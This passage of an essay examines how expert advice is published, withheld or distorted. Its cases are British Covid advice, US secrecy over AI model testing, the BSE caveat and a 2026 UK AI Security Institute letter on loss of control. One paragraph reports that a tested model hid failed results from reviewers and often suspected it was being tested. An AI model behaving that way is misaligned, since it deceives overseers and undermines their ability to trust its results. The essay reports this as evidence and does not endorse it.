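Checking also covers only part of an assessment. In the railway example, another team could repeat the 40 trials and count how often the agent worked around a restriction. They could not confirm the one-in-five chance of a serious failure this way, because that figure depended partly on the advisers' judgement.

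### A second audience

Publishing advice adds listeners who also act on it. Farrell and Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that an added audience can make a speaker more or less believable.

The table gives two invented cases for an institute that tests AI models. Each number is what the institute gains if that audience believes a warning rather than an all-clear.

| Case | True state of the model | Gain through the minister | Gain through the second audience | Total if public |
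| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals are listening | Dangerous | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| | Harmless | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| Companies are listening | Dangerous | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| | Harmless | −2 | −4 | −6 |

In the hospital case, the institute gets money from the minister for warnings whether or not they are true, so the minister has no reason to believe a private one. If the institute publishes a warning, hospitals that read it stop using the model. This makes the institute a little better off if the model is dangerous and much worse off if it is useful. The institute therefore gains from publishing a warning only if it is true, so the minister can believe what it publishes. Farrell and Gibbons call this *discipline*.

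In the company case, the institute would be honest with the minister in private. But the companies lend it their models voluntarily and withdraw them after any public warning. Even a true warning would leave the institute worse off, so it never publishes one, and nobody learns anything from its all-clears. This loss of honest advice in public is called *subversion*.

Government AI testers face both pressures. Much of their access to unreleased models depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, which makes subversion a real danger, and outside researchers who read their reports can embarrass them for a careless claim.

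### What happened when SAGE published

Britain tried both private and public advice in 2020. SAGE began meeting about the virus in January, and at first the government did not release its papers or its members' names. Vallance told MPs in April that keeping the names secret protected members' safety and shielded them from lobbying. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), SAGE's advice was published from 29 May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown began. Until then, outsiders had little to compare ministers' decisions against.

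Because SPI-M-O's papers were published, Birch could trace who had chosen the assumptions behind the winter scenario. Publication did not obviously make the modellers timid. After it began, they still warned that the epidemic could exceed the worst case, and later that it was doing so. Nobody can know whether they would have been blunter in private.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) interviewed officials about Britain's freedom of information law and found little sign that it had made them write less frankly. A sharper test came in 1993, when members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that staff kept near-verbatim transcripts of their meetings. The Fed soon agreed to publish these after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then voiced less disagreement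 with the chairman. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found some of the same conformity, but also that newer members came better prepared, which they judged the larger effect.

The Fed published what each person said, whereas SAGE's minutes mostly summarise the discussion without attributing views. This may explain why publication did less visible harm at SAGE.

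In November 2025, Hallett recommended that in a major emergency the British governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice "at the earliest opportunity", along with the minutes of expert groups. She allowed exceptions for good reasons, such as commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security and legal privilege.

The government replied in March 2026 that it broadly agreed with her recommendations. On this one, the Cabinet Office promised that the Government Office for Science would try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable, with sensitive information removed. It made no such promise about economic or social advice, and much of its answer described a website on preparing for emergencies and scripts for medical officers to read out in a national power cut.

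It also widened the grounds for secrecy. The government of the day would weigh the nature of the emergency, "the maturity of the technical advice and public opinion". Maturity is a fair concern, because an early estimate that turns out wrong can do damage, as NASA's ozone warning did. Public opinion is a much worse criterion. A government most wants to withhold advice when the public would be angry to learn that ministers had rejected it, which is also when publication is most useful.

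### The American testing centre stops publishing

The United States moved towards secrecy in 2026. CAISSI, then called CAISI, had published evaluations such as its study of DeepSeek's models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies are to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order makes no provision for telling the public.

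The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. It does not mention CAISI and gives the director of NIST, the centre's parent body, only a consultative role.

A week later, on 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of these officials. The officials were worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological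 weapons. The centre would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

According to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

An early objection came from the president's own party. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd accepted the NSA's role and acknowledged the risk that foreign governments would steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.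 He asked for the centre to resume publishing "to the extent possible".

The centre also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's head then also became the centre's acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November.

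### A framework that the public cannot read

The government finished the testing framework at about the time the order required, but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through a draft on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. She could not establish whether officials withheld it for national security, to avoid comment from outside experts, or for some other reason.

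Three days later, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that often challenges the administration, sent requests for the documents to the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios, the Treasury and a bureau of the Commerce Department. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the complete text of the framework and for information on which companies were taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority.

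Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, when it had still received no documents. It argued in its complaint that the records would lose their value within weeks (Protect Democracy, 2026). New models were already going through the secret review, and Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government wanted for GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

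In a letter to the president on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners praised the administration's aims but also asked it to release the framework. More than two dozen groups from the left and the right signed the letter, Semafor reported. The framework was still secret the next day, according to CBS News.

By mid-September Protect Democracy had reached an agreement with the government and narrowed its request. But on 30 October Cairncross's office refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which describes the official letter and its accompanying index, the agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record was a seven-page document called "Voluntary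 AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

The government relied on three exemptions for that document. Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. Exemption 5 protects, among other things, officials' discussions before a decision, on the theory that they will speak less candidly if outsiders may read what they say. Exemption 5 fits a draft better than a finished framework, because American courts generally do not let an agency use it to hide rules the agency has adopted. Even if a court rejected Exemption 5 here, the government could still rely on the other two.

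### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

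The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a report citing two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, some critics feared that the centre's findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

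Neither account contains evidence that anyone changed a finding. The supporters also have a point, since advisers have little effect if nobody in the White House listens to them. Moving advisers closer to the principal could even help them be candid, if it brought their aims closer to the principal's.

But informal reporting leaves no record from which outsiders could tell whether the advice arrived intact. A congressional committee could count Cooney's edits because the drafts existed. If a CAISSI official tells a White House official by phone that a model is dangerous, and is told that the word is too strong, there may be no draft to compare. If there is no published report either, the public cannot find out what the evidence supported or what the advisers wrote, which are two of the four things that the test in the first section compares.

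### The case for secrecy and the reply

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret besides the risk that attackers will copy a published method. Published test questions lose their value because developers can train their models on them. The NSA may know about software weaknesses that it cannot describe without revealing how it found them. And companies may refuse to hand over unreleased models if their confidential information could end up in a public report, which is the subversion problem in the company example.

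Critics answer that the secrecy keeps information from the wrong people. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that companies will presumably learn their own models' scores, while the public and many of the security staff who protect American infrastructure will not. Protect Democracy (2026) made this argument to the court. The argument is strong for any model already on sale, because attackers can try the model themselves, while a hospital's two-person IT department probably cannot test it properly.

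The security argument also justifies only some of the government's secrecy. It might justify withholding the exact threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, since a developer could aim just below it. But it is hard to see how publishing the legal authority for the framework would help a hacker. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

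There is also reason to doubt that the framework is voluntary. Forlini notes that in June, before it existed, the government had in effect used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened its security. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, and has retaliated against AI companies before. The group is a party to a lawsuit and puts its case strongly. But outsiders cannot test its claim, or the government's denial that it is running a licensing scheme, without knowing the terms.

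The Associated Press compared CAISSI with the agency that crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. The comparison is only partly fair, because details of how an AI system fails could help someone misuse it, while crash results do not help anyone cause a collision. Still, AI buyers need roughly the same information as car buyers, the test result and a short explanation, without the full procedure.

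### Between secrecy and publication

Governments have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Advisers are more likely to be granted one of these options if they ask for it before they know what they will find.

The simplest way to combine private and public advice is to delay publication. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details, and testers could treat a dangerous AI capability in a similar way. The parties should set the date in advance, since a report promised for "when appropriate" may never appear. Long delays are a problem for AI because the maker may have replaced the model by the time the finding is published. A useful compromise would be to publish the overall judgement when the model goes on sale and the supporting detail later.

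A redacted version can be published at once without the dangerous details, but the cuts can distort the finding. This happened in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies wrote a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and, a few days later, a public paper based on it. The public paper left out phrases such as "we judge" and played down disagreements among the agencies. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that dropping these caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. The experts who wrote an AI assessment should therefore approve the redacted version, which should keep the assessment's statements of likelihood and confidence, and its caveats, unless revealing them would be dangerous.

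Advisers can also put the secret material in a classified annex and show it to legislators, so that somebody outside the executive branch can compare the public text with the full one. This works only if legislators read the annex. In 2004 *The Washington Post* reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read the Iraq estimate beyond its summary before Congress voted on the war. Legislators would also need staff with a security clearance and enough technical knowledge to understand a test of an AI model. Even then, a legislator who found a serious discrepancy could not describe it in public, but could refuse to renew a programme or demand a corrected summary.

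For the American framework and CAISSI's reports, the options could combine as follows.

| Document | Reason to keep some of it secret | What the government could release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account of how a model carried out an attack | Others could copy it | A general description at once; the details after a fixed delay, if the flaws are fixed; the full account to legislators |
| Overall judgement of a model's danger | It might point attackers to a useful model | The likelihood, confidence and caveat on the day of release |
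| Test questions and exact thresholds | Developers could train on them or aim just below them | A description of the method; the questions once testers have replaced them |
| Terms of the framework and its legal basis | Little, apart from thresholds | The text, with thresholds removed |
| Names of participating companies | Some may want confidentiality | The names of companies that agree, and the total number |

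The index of withheld records shows that even secret documents can be partly disclosed, since it gives their titles, dates and lengths without their contents. CAISSI could publish a similar list of the models it has tested. Readers would then know which models had been assessed, and a developer whose model had done well would have a reason to ask for the assessment to be released. If other developers did not ask, readers might infer that their models had done less well.

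Somebody other than the principal also has to settle disputes about what to cut. In American records cases, a judge can read the withheld documents in private and order the release of any part that the law does not protect. But the government took 12 weeks to refuse Protect Democracy's request, and any court ruling on the refusal would come later still. AI models may be out of date within months, so a reviewer inside the government but outside the chain of command, with a deadline of a few days, would be more useful.

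## Turning the advice into a minister's statement

Publishing advice lets people check what a minister says about it, but it does not make the minister quote it properly. For seven years, British ministers and officials repeated the reassuring part of a published scientific report on BSE ("mad cow disease") and left out its warning. In November 2026 a British prime minister read MPs a warning about AI without removing its uncertainty. Both cases are documented well enough to compare the advice with the statement, sentence by sentence.

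### What the Southwood working party wrote

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. It spread through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. In 1988 the government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to advise on the disease and whether it endangered people.

In February 1989 they reported that they expected cattle to prove a "dead-end host", an animal that catches a disease but does not pass it on to other species, and thought it "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". In the next sentence they added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

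The first sentence is about likelihood and the second about severity, and a minister needs both. Suppose that "most unlikely" meant a chance of one in 100 and "extremely serious" meant 10,000 deaths. The expected loss would be 100 deaths, which is ample reason to keep cattle brains out of meat pies. Someone who had heard only the first sentence would see no reason to act.

The evidence for "most unlikely" was weak. It rested mainly on scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than 200 years without any known harm to people. But nobody had shown that BSE came from scrapie, and laboratory work had suggested that such diseases can change which animals they infect after passing through a new species. They also take years to produce symptoms, so the absence of human cases in 1989 did little to show that people were safe.

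The working party advised makers of baby food to leave out certain cattle organs but did not explain why adults could safely go on eating them. Southwood later said that the group had considered asking for a ban on cattle brains in all human food but dropped the idea because the agriculture ministry would not have accepted it, an example of anticipatory softening of a recommendation.

The government then went further than its advisers and, in November 1989, banned cattle brain, spinal cord and several other organs from human food in England and Wales. That was a sensible response to the caveat, and it probably saved lives. But ministers and officials still spoke publicly as if there were no caveat.

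### From "most unlikely" to "safe"

In May 1990 vets reported that a Siamese cat had died of a disease like BSE, which nobody had recorded in a cat before. Newspapers took this as a sign that the disease could jump between species, and several local authorities took beef off school menus. On 16 May the chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, announced that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could safely eat British beef. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and took a bite himself when she declined. The Meat and Livestock Commission, which promoted the industry, ran its own publicity saying that beef was safe.

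David King, who became the government's chief scientific adviser in 2000, retells the burger episode in Prospect and wrongly writes that scientists had already linked a human brain disease to infected beef when it happened. Doctors identified that disease only in 1996, so Gummer was dismissing a risk that was still uncertain.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | The caveat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1989 | Southwood's working party | Harm to people is most unlikely, but would be extremely serious | Stated in full |
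| May 1990 | Acheson, chief medical officer | Everyone can eat British beef safely | Missing |
| December 1995 | Stephen Dorrell, health secretary | There is no conceivable risk | Contradicted |
| December 1995 | John Major, prime minister | There is no scientific evidence that BSE can pass to people | Missing |
| March 1996 | Dorrell | BSE is the most likely explanation for ten human cases | It had come true |

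Acheson had some basis for calling beef "safe" in 1990. He was speaking of beef after the ban on the riskiest organs, and the government's new expert committee on BSE also considered the remaining risk tiny. But Southwood's group had assessed whether BSE could harm people, while Acheson was answering a different question, whether people could go on eating beef. His answer depended on slaughterhouses removing the banned parts, and few listeners would have known that. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit for food.

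Officials also kept citing the 1989 conclusion after the evidence had changed. One sick cat was a reason to doubt the "dead-end host" forecast, on which the reassurance partly rested, though it did not prove that people were in danger. Major was right that nobody had shown transmission to people, but the disease incubates for years, so nobody could have expected to show it by then.

On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told the House of Commons that doctors had found ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease, in unusually young people. The government's advisers thought the most likely explanation was contact with BSE before the 1989 ban. A week later the European Commission banned the export of British beef to any country.

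### Why the caveat disappeared

The government that took office in 1997 set up a public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips, which reported in October 2000. It concluded that the previous government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed that the risk to people was remote, and they wanted to prevent an alarmist reaction. According to the inquiry, "a consuming fear of provoking an irrational public scare" had shaped how they talked about the risk throughout. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake.

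This explanation is more troubling than deceit because honest people can easily do the same. Someone who is sure that a risk is remote will see a caveat about it as a source of needless panic. But the caveat is there in case that person is wrong, so confidence in the finding is a poor reason to omit the caveat.

The inquiry found that the reassurance also weakened the precautions. The government had not told the public, or those who had to carry out and enforce the rules, that people might be at risk. A slaughterman who has heard for years that beef is safe has little reason to spend extra time removing a scrap of spinal cord. The inquiry also criticised Southwood's group for not explaining the basis of its conclusion, and noted that others then cited this provisional opinion as settled science.

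Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone are more critical of the agriculture ministry than Phillips was. In *BSE: Risk, Science and Governance* (2005), they blame its two jobs, promoting farming and protecting consumers, and argue that officials used scientific advice as cover for commercially motivated decisions. The inquiry had rejected the charge that the ministry's policy favoured producers over consumers. Southwood's remark about the brain ban supports the critics, since it suggests that his group adjusted its advice to what the ministry would tolerate. The offal ban supports Phillips, because a ministry that cared only about farmers would hardly have gone further than its own scientists asked. The two accounts are partly compatible, since officials who want an industry to survive will find it easier to believe that its product is harmless.

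The new variant has killed 178 people in Britain. Vets confirmed BSE in more than 180,000 British cattle, and the authorities slaughtered about 4.4 million as a precaution. In August 2000 a team of epidemiologists still could not rule out as many as 136,000 deaths. Public trust also suffered, because people who had heard for years that beef was safe felt betrayed in March 1996.

The inquiry's remedy was openness, including about uncertainty. King recalls that it wanted chief scientific advisers to be free to explain their advice in the media, and that he persuaded Tony Blair and Gordon Brown to let him do so on everything except security. He thinks later governments undid much of this by having the prime minister's office vet media requests. (Britain also set up an independent food safety regulator in 2000.)

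### The AI Security Institute's letter

On Sunday 29 November 2026 the two directors of the UK AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Two days earlier a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham was due to appear before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, on the Monday. His office published the letter that afternoon at his request, and the institute posted it on its website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

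The letter makes three main claims. The first is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and the directors see evidence that this is speeding up development. They say it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go, but believe the prospect of full self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

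On loss of control, they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that on the current course AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, also quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may arrive only after the acceleration has begun.

The third claim, about safety techniques, is the firmest. The directors write that current methods have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors also told Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend.

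Faisal cites as evidence Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Faisal also reports that when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected that it was being tested. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still.

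### What Burnham said about it

Liam Byrne, one of the committee chairs, asked about the danger of companies using AI to improve AI. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham said he would publish the letter that afternoon and asked to read out two key passages. One was on self-improvement and included the words "How far this goes is highly uncertain". The other was the directors' conclusion about control. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes him reading it with the caveat "though remain highly uncertain" included. He also told the committee that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

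Burnham's statement does about as well as a spoken statement can on the part of the four-part test that compares the advice with the principal's account of it. Burnham identified the advisers, used their words, included their doubts and made the rest of the advice public within hours.

The Prime Minister's Office's news release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), was looser. It went out about ten minutes before the letter and does not contain the words "highly uncertain". Some doubt remains, since Burnham says in it that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves few people or none. But the quotation for journalists is more definite, with Burnham saying that AI is advancing towards systems that could build themselves "without human control" and that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

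In the passage Burnham read out, the directors wrote of AI building AI without human *involvement*, but the release has him speak of human *control*. A company might let AI systems design a new model with no human help and still be able to inspect it, test it and switch it off, or it might keep engineers involved at every step and lose control because they cannot understand what they are building. The directors treat the two as connected but separate, arguing that less human involvement would make control harder, while anyone who reads only the release will take them for the same thing.

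The release also attributes Burnham's view to his conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday. Asking them was sensible because they know things the institute does not. But a reader cannot tell which parts of the view came from the government's own testers and which from people who sell AI.

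The release's largest omission is the limits of safety techniques. Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for international agreement. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. According to his advisers, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI does what people want. A government can still adopt this as a goal, but someone who has seen only the release may think the only obstacle is getting countries to agree, and not realise that the method does not exist yet.

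Burnham also wrote to the committee, and his office published the two-page letter that evening (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). MPs therefore had his spoken answers, his letter and the full advice within a day of the advisers signing it.

### How the press rendered it

Reuters and Self both quoted the sentence with its doubt intact, but headlines had less room for it. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) first appeared at 14:58, before the government had published the letter, so its headline could only be based on what Burnham was saying. Woollacott's headline adds "soon" and refers to AI that could "operate" without human control, whereas the letter's warning is about how AI is developed. In Denmark, Fischer-Nielsen's *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (2026) had a headline about a letter that was sending shivers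 down people's spines.

Faisal quotes the directors' doubt in the article, but the headline changes "could" to "is". *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI, went further. It credits Reuters with reporting the institute's finding that recursive self-improvement "has sped up sharply in recent months". Reuters had reported that same day that the *prospect* of it had come closer, so the digest presented a possibility as something already happening.

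| Version | Wording | Doubt that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The directors' letter, and Burnham reading it | "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI "could" outrun control | "Highly uncertain" and "could" |
| PoliticsHome headline | AI "Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It" | "Could" |
| Faisal's headline | AI "Is Outpacing Human Oversight" | None |
| AIAIAI.FYI, on self-improvement | It "has sped up sharply" | None |

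The shorter versions were more comforting than the original in the BSE case and more frightening here. We would expect both results if people who shorten a text keep its main claim and cut the qualification, whether the qualification makes the claim more or less alarming. So a government trying not to cause alarm cannot rely on the press to restore the doubt that its own release leaves out.

### Weaknesses in the letter itself

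Quoting advice faithfully also repeats any faults in it, and this letter is open to criticism. "Highly uncertain" is honest, but like "cannot be excluded" it doesn't indicate how likely the harm is, so a prime minister cannot tell how burdensome a precaution would be justified. "Potentially significant consequences for harm" could mean a string of bad cyberattacks or something far worse, and the conclusion gives no timeframe.

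The directors had reasonable grounds for not giving a probability. Nobody has a tested method for estimating one, four pages written for a prime minister are not a full assessment, and a figure might have dominated the coverage. Still, they could have given a wide range with their reasons, or described what they would expect to see within a year if the worry were justified. Describing those signs would also have answered a harder objection. If clear evidence may come only once the acceleration is under way, a year without it will not count against the warning, and a sceptic may fairly ask what evidence would.

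The institute also has interests, since a body that tests AI matters more when people worry about AI. The government's latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services. These interests are a reason to look at the measurements behind the warning, which outsiders can assess more easily than the directors' motives, but they aren't evidence that the directors exaggerated.

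### Why one caveat survived

De Zoete and Burnikell's wording helped their caveat survive. They put it inside the finding, between "We believe" and "that", so a speaker who wanted to drop it would have had to cut words from the middle of a quotation. Southwood's group put its caveat in a separate sentence after the finding, so a speaker could omit it by ending the quotation one sentence early. Advisers can easily put their caveats inside their findings.

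Burnham also read the text aloud instead of summarising it. The advice on BSE reached the public mostly through summaries, and each speaker could start from the previous speaker's version. Southwood's report was public too, so publication alone cannot explain the difference.

The most important difference is probably what each government wanted. In 1990 the caveat threatened beef sales and contradicted the ministers' message. In 2026 the warning suited Burnham, who was asking other countries to agree on AI safety and setting up a cabinet committee on AI. The public had also just seen a cyberattack that he said AI tools had enabled. Admitting that the advisers were unsure did him little political harm, since an uncertain danger is still a good reason for talks. A fair comparison with BSE would be a letter the prime minister did not want, for instance one advising the government to delay an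 AI system it had already promised to the health service.

The reassurance about beef became firmer over seven years, while the AI letter has been public for less than a week.

### Whether the letter changed anything

It is too early to say whether the advice affected any decision. The letter arrived on a Sunday, and by the Monday Burnham had four guardrails, a cabinet committee and a name for the agreement he wants, the "Manchester Compact". Officials can hardly have prepared these overnight. Byrne's question shows that Burnham had already promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Byrne also writes that his own committee had published many of the principles in a report a fortnight before. The letter may therefore have given reasons for a plan that already existed. Burnham could still have heard the same advice privately for months,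 in which case the institute would have influenced him in a way outsiders could not see.

The first commitments will be easy to check. The government has promised a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, and the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The compact itself may have to wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, though Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait that long to act. None of these steps would by itself alter the "current course" that worried the directors, because a company could welcome all of them and keep building AI with AI at the same speed. It is not yet known whether the government will ask for anything that slows a company down or requires Britain to give something up.

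### Comparing a statement with its source

Anyone with both texts can make the following checks in about half an hour.

- Underline every word of doubt in the advice ("unlikely", "could", "we believe") and look for each one in the statement. Do the same in reverse, because a speaker may have added certainty or a date.
- Read the sentence after the one that the minister quoted. If it begins with "nevertheless", "however" or "if", the quotation probably stopped too early.
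- Check that both texts answer the same question. "Can this disease harm people?" and "is beef safe?" are different questions.
- Write down what has to be true for the reassurance to hold, such as slaughterhouses following the rules, and ask who has checked it lately.
- Look at the date of the advice and ask what has happened since. A finding can be quoted word for word and still be out of date.
- List the main findings and tick off those that the statement mentions. An omitted finding is harder to notice than a changed one.
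- If the statement draws on several people, find out which claim came from whom.
- Repeat the comparison a year later with the leaflets, parliamentary answers and advertisements that people see by then.

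## Deciding with or against the advice

Burnham quoted his advisers accurately, but he still has to decide what to do about their warning. His decision could turn out badly even if nobody distorts their advice, because the advisers may be mistaken, or they may be right and he may prefer another course.

Advice is *sound* if the evidence available at the time supported it, and *mistaken* otherwise. A decision-maker can follow or override either kind, which gives four outcomes.

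| | Followed | Overridden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound advice | The result can still be bad, because the advisers gave a probability and the unlikely thing happened. Example: the British lockdown of 23 March 2020, as Hallett sees it. | The principal is responsible, and the question is whether the reasons were good. Example: England in September 2020. |
| Mistaken advice | The advisers share the responsibility. Example: British policy in early March 2020, in part. | The principal was right to doubt. Example: the 1989 ban on cattle offal in human food, which went further than Southwood's group had asked. |

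After a disaster, people tend to assume that somebody suppressed a warning. Suppose a panel puts the chance of serious harm at 15% for each of 20 unconnected AI systems, and a minister allows them all because each would do a lot of good. If the panel is right, about three will cause serious harm. Each case will look like a scandal, even though the advice was sound and the minister may have quoted it word for word. If none of the 20 caused serious harm, that would cast more doubt on the panel's estimate, which implies only about a 4% chance of that outcome.

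So the result of a single decision is weak evidence about the advice behind it. One has to look at what the advisers knew and wrote at the time and what the principal did with it. Hallett's inquiry did this for two British decisions of 2020 that belong in different parts of the table.

### March 2020

In early March 2020 the British government was trying to slow the coronavirus rather than stop it. It wanted to spread infections over a longer period, so that hospitals could cope, and to tighten restrictions gradually. Research Professional News' *Lack of adequate data and over-reliance on mathematical models* reports that two House of Commons committees concluded in October 2021 that this policy was wrong, and that ministers had pursued it because of the official scientific advice.

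The scientists have admitted much of this. The BBC reported that key advisers told the inquiry they had underestimated how fast the virus spread. Vallance said they had been wrong to think that measures short of a lockdown could be applied precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer.

Some of these errors were hard to avoid. Britain tested so few people that nobody could see how far the virus had spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* explains that it became clear only by 13 March that there were several times more cases than estimated. The error about "behavioural fatigue" was easier to avoid. Whitty and Vallance at first preferred to delay a lockdown, partly because they feared that people would tire of the rules. Hallett, quoted in The New World, found that this worry "had no grounding in behavioural science". The government had a panel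 of behavioural scientists who could have checked it. But other behavioural teams worked in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street, and Hallett cites the advice on fatigue as an example of what happened when nobody was clearly accountable.

According to the BBC, Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's adviser at the time, goes further and says the experts "advised us to do almost nothing". The inquiry criticised him, so he has an interest in blaming the experts, and he declined its offer to respond before publication. But the MPs' verdict is broadly consistent with his claim.

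The advice then changed within days. On 16 March the government asked people to isolate if they were ill and to keep their distance from others, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. Hallett considers the advice clear and compelling by then, and rejects the criticism that the lockdown itself was wrong. She thinks the four UK governments had left themselves no choice, partly because they had wasted February.

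Ministers therefore followed partly mistaken advice and then followed sound advice somewhat late. Most of the failure can be explained without any distortion of the advice. The exception is that the modellers had been slow to study a lockdown because they doubted politicians would accept one.

Ministers still bear some responsibility, because they could have asked harder questions. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) complain that Hallett never explains why people accepted assumptions such as fatigue so uncritically. Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, and Jefferson are prominent critics of Britain's pandemic policy, but their question is fair. Hallett gives part of the answer. SAGE's advice reached ministers only through Whitty and Vallance, so ministers rarely questioned the scientists who had written it. Helen MacNamara, then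 deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett said in *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication day, that if the lockdown had come a week earlier, deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 would have been 48% lower, or about 23,000 fewer.

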